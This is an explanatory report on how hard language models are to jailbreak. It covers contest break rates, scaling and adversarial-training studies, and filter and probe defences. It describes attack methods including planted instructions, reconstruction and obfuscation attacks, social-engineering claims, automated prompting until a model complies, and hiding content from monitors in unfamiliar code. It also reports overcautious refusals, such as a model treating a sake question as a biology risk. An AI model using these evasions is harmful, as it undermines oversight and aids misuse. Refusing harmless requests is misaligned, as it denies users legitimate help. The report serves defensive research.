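In an earlier contest, in March and April 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time, according to Gray Swan (2025). The drop to 2.8% is not good evidence of progress, because the models, tasks and participants were all different. Developers may have improved their safeguards a great deal while contestants became more skilled.

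Gray Swan also tests individual models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, using attacks from its public contests. The figures for three models released in November 2026 give the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These results are consistent with FAR.AI's finding that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no universal jailbreaks. Gray Swan counts every individual success, while FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on at least 75% of the requests in a field. Dozens of attacks could therefore each work on one request without any of them counting as a universal jailbreak. An attacker who needs help with every step of a long project would want a universal jailbreak, but someone with a single question might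 need an attack to work only once.

Lowering a model's break rate can also make it less useful. A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak, but it would also be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index that measures both how well a model refuses harmful requests, including under common jailbreak techniques, and how well it answers harmless ones. The same trade-off appears in image classifiers, where the defended models make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

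### From one attempt to a thousand

A break rate of 0.3% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects the chances of another, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The next table applies this formula to several of Gray Swan's rates.

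| Break rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (hardest model in the contest) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical misuse) | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.8% (contest average) | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 11.4% (easiest model in the contest) | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To reach a 95% chance of success, an attacker would need about 25 attempts on the easiest model and about 1,000 on the hardest. A patient person could make either number of attempts, and a computer program could do so easily.

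FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 comes from the same arithmetic in reverse. If 0.3% of the possible combinations of its techniques were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one about 95% of the time. A sample with none therefore suggests the true share is below 0.3%. Timm and colleagues converted that limit into a minimum cost, which applies only to attacks that use FAR.AI's techniques.

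The formula assumes that attempts are independent. This is reasonable for combinations a computer picks at random, but it is a poor assumption for people trying to break a chatbot, because their attempts resemble one another. A model that recognises one version of a trick will probably recognise a slightly reworded version too.

Suppose, for example, that one kind of attack in ten works 3% of the time against a certain model, and the other nine kinds never work. The average break rate is still 0.3%. An attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed if it is the kind that works, and will certainly fail otherwise. The chance of success is therefore about 10%, not the 95% expected from 1,000 independent attempts at the average rate. But an attacker who already knows which kind works can reach 95% in about 100 attempts instead of 1,000.

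Timm and colleagues had to allow for similarity when they estimated costs, since ten jailbreaks that are minor variations on one idea amount to roughly one weakness. They measured the overlap between two attacks by dividing the number of techniques that both use by the number that appear in either, after leaving out any technique common to all the attacks. In the simplest case, where N jailbreaks are equally effective and every pair has the same overlap r, their formula for the effective number of distinct jailbreaks becomes

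N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Ten jailbreaks with no overlap count as ten. With an overlap of one half, they count as only 1.8.

Attackers also differ in skill and persistence. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in Gray Swan's November contest achieved a break, though the average participant made more than 1,200 attempts. If everyone had made that many, each with an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically nobody would have failed. Those who failed may have been less skilled, or many may have given up early. At 2.8% per attempt, a person who stops after ten attempts has about a 75% chance of failing, close to the share of participants who failed. The totals alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

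Successes also tend to cluster. Participants who broke a model at least once did so 133 times on average. A red-teamer who finds an attack that works can reuse it, perhaps on another request or model, and one who fails can learn from the refusal. Both make later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula implies.

Outside a contest, a developer that monitors its service may notice hundreds of suspicious requests, ban the account and block the method. FAR.AI's announcement describes a race in which an attacker may find a vulnerable model, give up, or attract the attention of security staff. A contest's break rate does not include the chance of getting caught, so 1,000 attempts may be much harder to make in practice than the table suggests.

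A model with a low break rate can still have a lasting weakness, because the rate measures how much work an attack takes and the weakness remains as long as any attack can succeed. Cutting the rate from 3% to 0.3% means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which may be enough to stop most people. It does not stop a determined attacker who can avoid detection, and if that attacker publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer responds. None of the 24 ranked models in the November contest had a break rate of zero. If participants had divided their attempts evenly among all 26 models, the most resistant one would have received about 220,000 messages and been broken roughly 650 times.

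## Have larger and more capable models become harder to attack?

The best-defended models now take experts hours to jailbreak, and they are far larger and more capable than the models of a few years ago. But most of the evidence suggests that the improvement came from the money and effort developers spent on defence. This matters for the skeptics' forecasts because Mitchell's 2018 claim was about deeper networks and larger datasets alone.

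"Scale" can mean four things here:

- Parameters are a model's adjustable weights. Developers add them to make a model more capable in general.
- Training data is the text or images a model learns from. More of it also makes a model more capable in general.
- Adversarial training shows a model attacked inputs along with the right answers. The computing work, or compute, that goes into it is spent on defence.
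- Reasoning is text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Longer reasoning uses more compute on every request.

### Size without defence

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared language models of different sizes. Their Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and their newer Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They trained the models to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews.

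They then attacked each text by adding a short string to the end. The weakest of their three attacks tried random strings. The strongest, greedy coordinate gradient, used a copy of the model to find changes to the string that would increase the model's error, and repeated this many times. An attack succeeded if the model classified the original text correctly but got it wrong once the string was added, so a small model's ordinary mistakes were not counted as successful attacks.

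Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the strongest attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to say whether one word was longer than another. The Qwen2.5 results were just as mixed.

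Larger models always took more compute to attack, because every attempt involves running the model. In a separate test of whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests, resistance to attack also rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because those models had already had safety training.

The effect of training data is harder to isolate. Qwen2.5 was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, which is sixty times as many as Pythia's 300 billion. The Qwen2.5 models were still vulnerable to attack, and their robustness varied less with size than Pythia's did. Howe and colleagues suspect that the data partly explains this, but the two families differ in too many other ways to be sure.

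### Adversarial training and the cost of attack

Howe and colleagues then trained the same classifiers to resist attack. In each round, they attacked a model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

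The contrast with adversarial training is clearest on spam, where making models larger had been an unreliable defense. An attack that had fooled Pythia models half the time succeeded less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that took only 0.001% of the compute used to create the models.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of resistance, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. When the attacker moved the adversarial string from the very end of the text to near the end, large models kept most of their resistance and small models kept less. When the attacker put the string at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

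Attackers can spend more too. Howe and colleagues estimated the compute an attacker needs to fool a Pythia spam filter 2% of the time, as the defender spends more on adversarial training. Their trend lines have the form

attacker's cost = k × (defender's cost)ˢ,

with s below 1 for every size of model. If s were one half, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. An attacker who can match each increase in the defender's budget therefore gains ground.

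The multiplier k rises with model size, however, so using the same resources for defence protects a large model more than a small one. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would require more resources than defending it. This is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 12 billion weights, and defenders fared worse against kinds of attack that the training had not covered.

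### A predicted ceiling for image classifiers

Researchers had already tried to work out how far adversarial training could take image classifiers. In 2024, for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset on CIFAR-10 and fitted a formula to the results. For computer-generated training images of perfect quality, it becomes

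loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The loss is a measure of error that covers both ordinary and attacked pictures.

The small exponents make progress slow. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Doing both takes more than 350 times the compute, because training compute grows with N multiplied by D.

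The last term never shrinks. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to robust accuracy with a second fitted formula, roughly

robust accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss.

With unlimited weights and images, the loss falls to 0.48 and robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. If the images are as good as those from one of the better generators, the loss falls to about 0.56 and robust accuracy levels off near 84%.

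Getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. The record-holding model, at just under 74%, needed a little over 10²¹. The formula describes one family of networks and one way of training them, so a better method could do better than it predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to find a more efficient balance between weights and images. One of their models scored about a point higher than the previous record-holder with the same training compute and less than a third as many weights.

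They also compared the predicted ceiling with human performance. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the record-holding model and correctly named an average of about 64%. Assuming they would have recognised all of the other 7,371, their overall score would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

The match is suggestive, but it is based on three people and an attack designed to fool a network. An attack designed to fool those people might have lowered their score much further. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly matched their labels. Without those pictures, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

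### Longer reasoning

Adversarial training has to anticipate the attack, but a model that reasons for longer might detect a problem with an input it has never encountered. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They let two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer, without giving them adversarial training for the tasks.

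In one test, researchers gave a model an arithmetic problem and a passage it was supposed to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, whatever the problem was. Longer passages full of bad examples worked better, but at any given length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate also fell with longer reasoning in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in a web page.

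The results were much weaker for requests that a model should refuse. An automated attacker could usually get useful information within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. It often did this by rewording the request until the harmful purpose was no longer obvious. Zaremba and colleagues put this down to ambiguity, since even human judges often disagree about whether a general answer on a sensitive subject breaks the rules, whereas a sum has one right answer.

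Human attackers found o1-preview harder to break when it reasoned for longer. Forty red-teamers attacked the model at five reasoning settings without knowing which one they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, with the three in between all close to 16. The highest setting roughly doubled the attackers' work, which is a real gain, but it was far from stopping them.

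Later tests on other models support part of this. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open-source reasoning models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or, if the model stopped early, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue. When they raised the limit from 100 tokens to 16,000, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. The researchers had told the models to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning seems to have helped them do so. It made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests, with one model refusing about 70% of them at every length.

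Longer reasoning can also create a weakness. If an attacker can read the reasoning, any secret or dangerous instruction in it has leaked, even if the final answer is harmless. Each extra token is another chance for a leak, and in tests by Wu and colleagues, models that reasoned for longer leaked more.

A model that can act while it reasons is still at risk even if its reasoning is hidden. In a simulation where models called outside software while reasoning, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as the limit on its reasoning rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

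Reasoning also seems to work best on top of other defences. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helped more when a model was already robust, for example because its developers had trained it on attacked data. Differences in model size did not explain this pattern. Developers therefore cannot rely on longer reasoning to protect a model that starts with little resistance.

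### Jailbreak times at the AI Security Institute

Commercial models combine all four kinds of scale with other safeguards, so tests of them show how well they resist attack more clearly than why. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2023. Its red team leader, Xander Davies, summarised the findings in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025. The team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but some systems had become much harder to break.

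Davies's team needed about 10 minutes to break the safeguards of one model and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, to break those of a model released six months later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended fields. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier model, while the later one required a new attack.

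The same model can resist attacks well in one field and poorly in another. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Its size and general ability were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference, which Davies attributes to targeted investment by the developer. The time needed to jailbreak recent models from different companies also varied, from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours.

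Davies recalled that people once expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to refuse harmful requests reliably. To check, the institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 agent contest. More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but the correlation was weak (R² = 0.097).

R² measures how much better a straight line through the data predicts resistance than a guess that ignores capability and gives every model the average:

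R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared errors from the average).

A value of 1 would mean that a straight line predicted a model's resistance perfectly from its GPQA score, and 0 would mean that the line didn't help at all. The value of 0.097 means that the line accounts for 9.7% of the variation in resistance between models. Because the formula squares the errors, the line reduces the typical error by only about 5%, so a model's GPQA score is a poor predictor of how hard it is to attack.

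This is only a correlation. The models differed in their safeguards as well as their ability, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if a developer improved only one of them. The UK AI Security Institute also points out that greater ability can weaken a defence. If a model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring system does not, an attacker can use that language or code to talk to the model without the monitor understanding.

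Newer results do not clearly continue the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. Six hours is close to the earlier seven hours, but the tests covered different fields and the attackers had gained experience in between.

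The institute also found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about before release. FAR.AI later tried 1,500 static attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak, but the institute had expected that skilled attackers would find methods similar to its own with further work.

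### Better models for attackers

Attackers can use capable models too. The automated attacker in the study by Zaremba and colleagues was a small reasoning model. It had up to 25 attempts, and it read a description of each failure and worked out what to try next. Models should get better at this as they improve at planning and learning from mistakes. A new model may therefore resist last year's attackers well but face stronger ones.

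Experts already automate part of their attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that after a model refused a dangerous request, Davies's team sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

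Developers can run the same kind of search first and fix what they find. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* safety report, the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single chip would need about 80 years to do this. OpenAI devoted this large computing budget specifically to defence.

Greater size and general capability alone have improved robustness only slightly, or on some tasks but not others. Devoting compute and effort to defence has made some attacks require many times more resources, though skilled attackers were still finding universal jailbreaks in 2026.

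## Which methods made jailbreaks harder, and were they the skeptics' methods?

The largest measured gains against jailbreaks came from filters, separate neural networks that check users' requests and the model's answers. Developers train them on examples, much as they train the model itself. The skeptics might claim part of the credit, because some of those examples come from written rules. But the systems they proposed, in which a program applies rules by logic, have so far defended against jailbreaks mainly in research prototypes.

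### Training the model to refuse

Most developers start by training the model itself on examples of acceptable and harmful requests, each paired with a suitable answer. Some also use adversarial training. Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, described OpenAI's version in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. One model learns to find jailbreaks, a second learns to resist them, and the first then has to find new ones.

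Ordinary refusal training did little against skilled attackers in an Anthropic study. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a random tenth of the prompts that red-teamers had written to break one of the company's systems. About 16% worked on a model with no safety training, and about 14% on a model trained to refuse. The first figure is probably low because the red-teamers had often softened their questions to get past the safeguards. Adding a filter on prompts cut the success rate to 2%, and adding a second filter on answers cut it to 0.5%.

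Refusal training has improved since then. Gleave said some of the best models are now hard to jailbreak even when FAR.AI tests them without outside filters, though he gave no figures. Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but retraining a large model after each new jailbreak is slow and expensive.

### Reasoning over a written policy

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to identify the relevant safety policy and reason about it before answering. The developer then doesn't have to put its whole policy into every conversation, which would make the model process a long document each time.

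*STAR-1* (2025) shows how to build the training data. The researchers wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, giving its objective and the rules for responding. A language model sorted harmful requests into these categories, putting a request for help with an email to steal bank details under privacy, for example. A reasoning model then wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each request, and other models were trained on these examples.

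Reasoning uses more compute on every request, and longer reasoning alone did little to stop the automated jailbreaks that Zaremba and colleagues tried. Gleave values the method partly because it gives a monitor more to read. He said FAR.AI can usually jailbreak a model, but "it's really hard to get it to shut up" about its harmful plans in its reasoning. If he could keep only one defence, he would choose a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the answer. His second choice would be training the model to reason about whether to refuse.

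### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. Their name comes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary English. Sharma and colleagues turned the list into a filter in four steps:

1. They wrote the constitution. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
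2. A language model with no safety training wrote requests covering every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. They multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. They trained two classifiers on the results, along with a pool of harmless text. One checks the prompt. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token whether the full answer will be harmful, and stops the model if the estimate passes a threshold.

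The best-known results come from two different versions. About 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype, with up to $15,000 offered for a jailbreak that could extract answers to ten dangerous questions. No jailbreak extracted all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

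The second version was practical. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, though by more for chemistry questions, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of attacks that used techniques absent from its training. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a success rate of 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Anthropic also reports that a participant in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, found one universal jailbreak for this generation of classifiers.

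### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses exposed by further attacks. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through something innocent, such as computer code, and asks the model to reassemble the question. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The old output classifier read the answer without the prompt, so it could miss the disguised content.

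The team's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. To save compute, the team had a lightweight classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. Because the lightweight classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the final version, it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

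Red-teamers attacked each version with eight target questions. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Compute, with the old system as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
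| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system clearly uses much less compute. The gain in robustness is less certain, because serious breaks were so rare. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 breaks on average. If breaks occur independently, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none at that rate.

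The improvement in the refusal rate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for the final version. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their own tests, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new design.

No red-teamer in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but experts outside it found some for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

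Getting past the filters can also make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Gleave warned against relying on this effect, because other Anthropic researchers found almost no loss in some newer models.

### Reading the model's internal activations

The cheap first stage in Anthropic's final version is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

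probability of harm = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the total over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not set off an alarm.

The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced. For one open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

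Attacks got past the best probe about 1.4% of the time in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, almost matching a classifier that uses much more compute. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to miss different attacks. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Anthropic says internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. Gleave was more cautious, because a probe shares its activations with the model it protects, so an attack that distorts them might defeat both at once. The test on the 7,000 exchanges can't settle the disagreement because it was static. The red-teaming of the final version is better evidence, but it tested the probe and the separate classifier together.

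### Watching accounts

Banning users who repeatedly set off a model's safeguards hinders the trial and error that most jailbreaks depend on. Gleave considered it a weak defence for now, because a banned user can open another account or buy one from a reseller. Anthropic bars people in China from creating accounts, but he said everyone he knows there has one.

He suggested requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the latest model. Users would lose the unspent part if the developer banned them, so an attacker would need another deposit for every new account. Honest users would not have to prove their identity.

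Monitoring also limits how long a jailbreak stays useful. When a developer notices a new one, it can retrain a filter, which takes far less compute than retraining the main model. An attacker who uses a jailbreak widely therefore risks losing it, as can happen with an undisclosed flaw in ordinary software.

### Learned or symbolic?

All of these defences combine something that people write with something that a network learns.

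| Defence | What people write | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and adversarial training | Guidelines on which requests to refuse | To recognise such requests and refuse them |
| Policy reasoning | A safety policy | To find the relevant part and apply it |
| Constitutional Classifiers | A constitution | To recognise forbidden content, including in disguise |
| Activation probes | The same constitution | Which activations indicate harm |
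| Account monitoring | Conditions for a ban | To flag the suspicious requests that count towards one |

The ban comes closest to a symbolic rule, since a simple program could apply it. But it is an ordinary administrative measure and has little to do with the skeptics' proposals for abstraction, causal models or common sense.

The constitution is the hardest case to classify. It is a set of explicit rules that people can read and edit, and Anthropic can change them to apply the same method to a different danger. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones was essential for avoiding needless refusals. A skeptic could reasonably say that learning from examples alone was not enough and that engineers had to add explicit knowledge.

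However, the constitution's rules only shape the filter's training examples. No program checks requests against them by logic once the filter is in use. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers resisted jailbreaks better with the same amount of training data, and that more data and more varied disguises generally helped too. The constitution determines what the filter should block, but attackers mostly target the network's ability to recognise that content in translation, in code or in a riddle, which is entirely learned.

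Policy reasoning is closer to what the skeptics wanted, because the model works from a stated rule to a conclusion. But a network produces every step, and no separate program checks that the conclusion follows. Users can also argue with a network. Gleave said many of the most effective jailbreaks resemble social engineering, such as claiming to be a licensed scientist or telling the model that refusing is offensive in the user's culture. Such claims would not change a logic program's output unless its rules made an exception for them.

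### Filters that use logic

Amazon sells a product much closer to the skeptics' proposals. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced a tool that uses formal logic to check a language model's answers against a customer's policy, and claimed up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct answers. The customer uploads a document, such as its employee benefits policy, and language models translate it into logical rules. Language models later translate each chatbot answer into logic too, and a program tests whether the answer contradicts the rules.

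The tool is designed to catch mistakes rather than attacks. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that it offers no protection against prompt injection and may not evaluate text in code. It reports problems but does not block anything. It also checks only what its rules mention. A student's claim that a fake doctor's note entitles them to hand in homework late might pass if no rule requires the note to be genuine. AWS tells customers to add its content filters to guard against attacks.

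Gleave's account of the leading developers' defences includes no logic engine or knowledge base. Simpler rule-based filters exist, but according to the survey *SoK* (2025), learned filters work better against new jailbreaks.

The best evidence for the skeptics' remedy comes from a research prototype. Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, joined neural detectors for different kinds of harm to logical rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe". Each rule has a weight, w. The system considers every combination of true and false labels, and scores each one as

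(probability of the labels according to the detectors) × e^(total weight of the rules they obey).

It then divides the total score of the combinations in which the text is unsafe by the total score of all the combinations. Suppose the detectors give a 60% chance that a text concerns self-harm but only a 40% chance that it is unsafe. Giving the self-harm rule a weight of 2 raises the chance that the text is unsafe to 58%, above the 50% threshold.

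Kang and Li compared the system with a version that had the same detectors but no rules, and simply used the highest score from any detector. Across six sets of attacks, the version without rules caught an average of 74.7% of harmful prompts, and the version with rules caught 98.7%. The difference therefore came from how the system combined the detectors' scores.

That test contained no harmless prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On six ordinary datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts, the rules still helped, but the gain was smaller. The average score rose from 0.816 to 0.869, where 1 means perfect separation of safe from unsafe text. The attacks were also fairly weak. Researchers had optimised most of them against other models, and only one set targeted a copy of R²-Guard itself.

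*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer prototype, shows a drawback of stricter rules. It used a neural network to estimate the probability that each of 16 statements about a request and its answer was true, such as that the answer gives harmful steps. A logic program then applied rules to those probabilities. The comparison system used the same network to judge the whole exchange at once.

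| Filter | Harmful answers to 200 unsafe prompts | Needless refusals of 250 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Neural judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard let through fewer harmful answers than the neural judge (1 versus 12) but refused more safe requests (36 versus 13). The prompts included no jailbreaks, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to attack.

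Its one failure came when a user asked how to get another person's official record. The network estimated only a 6% probability that the request was harmful. The logic program correctly inferred from that estimate that the risk was low, and the answer went through. Chatterji and colleagues blame the network's estimates and the choice of statements, though they add that the answer was arguably safe because it referred the user to the proper office. An attacker who could lower those estimates could get a harmful request through without defeating the logic.

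*ConceptGuard* (2025) combines the two approaches differently, applying symbolic "and" and "or" rules to learned features inside the protected model. It blocks a prompt if the active features satisfy a rule.

### Managing the weakness or curing it

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the published defences they tested. They did not test Constitutional Classifiers, but in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was still finding universal jailbreaks for the best-defended models.

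Even so, Gleave has become more optimistic. He has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and spent much of that time arguing that attackers had the advantage. In 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders now seem to have the advantage, "with the right technologies", in one area: stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation.

He gave two reasons. First, developers can combine several defences, so if one fails, the others may still stop the attack. Second, the attacker's task is harder than with images. Fooling an image classifier takes only one wrong label, whereas getting help with a weapon requires a model to interpret the request correctly and comply for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it.

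The most successful red-teamer in the study by Sharma and colleagues got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. In their simple model, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps of a project has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting all ten. The steps would not be independent if the attacker had a universal jailbreak, which is why developers work so hard to prevent one.

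Gleave's optimism has limits. He said a universal jailbreak for the strongest models still takes weeks of work, which would deter many criminals but probably not a government. He was also worried about cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask similar questions. In biology, a developer can refuse anything close to a dangerous topic, though this inconveniences some users. For example, Claude Fable 5 treated his question about how sake ferments as a biology risk and passed it to a less capable model.

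A skeptic could reply that these methods reduce the weakness without eliminating it. The main network can still be fooled, and so can the networks developers have added around it. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that adding more filters does not solve the underlying problem, and Goodfellow had a similar objection to merely detecting altered images.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, support this reply. Their users can leave out the developer's filters and account checks, and FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. Some of these developers may also have put less effort into refusal training, so the missing filters may be only part of the explanation.

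The reply is a good argument that the weakness has lasted, but it does not support the skeptics' remedy. R²-Guard and PL-Guard are also filters that leave the underlying network unchanged, so if a filter cannot count as a cure, neither can they, even with added logic.

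## Does the skeptics' explanation of the weakness hold?

The explanation is partly right. As the skeptics argue, image classifiers rely on statistical patterns that people hardly use. But adversarial examples lie very close to pictures that the same classifiers label correctly, so distance from the training data explains them poorly. Models that are not neural networks have the weakness too. None of the explanations researchers developed for images covers every kind of jailbreak.

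### What the diagnosis predicts

Marcus's 2018 diagnosis combines a claim about distance from the training data with a claim about features. The first is that networks do well near their training data and break down further from it. Marcus wrote that vulnerability to fooling can be seen as an extension of this problem.

Gary Marcus claimed that networks learn correlations among "flat" features, as if the features were items of equal standing in an unstructured list. He made this point about grammar, but he also thought that networks might be unable to learn concepts as simple as "ball". On this view, a classifier learns which shapes and textures tend to go with the label "turtle", but has no concept of a turtle to check them against.

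If both claims are right, adversarial examples should lie far from the training data, and only models that learn correlations without abstractions should be vulnerable. People have the abstractions, so they should be hard to fool. Marcus was confident about this: "No healthy human being would ever mistake a turtle for a rifle."

### How far away adversarial examples are

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 brightness values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every value by 8/255 can move the picture a straight-line distance of at most

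(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.7.

For scale, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) calculate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that two pictures of random static are typically about 22.6 apart. Adversarial examples are therefore close to the original pictures, and many pictures further away are classified correctly. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise about 16 times as large as their adversarial changes, the classifier still got half the digits right. If distance from the original caused the errors, the classifier should have done worse on the noisy digits than on the adversarial ones.

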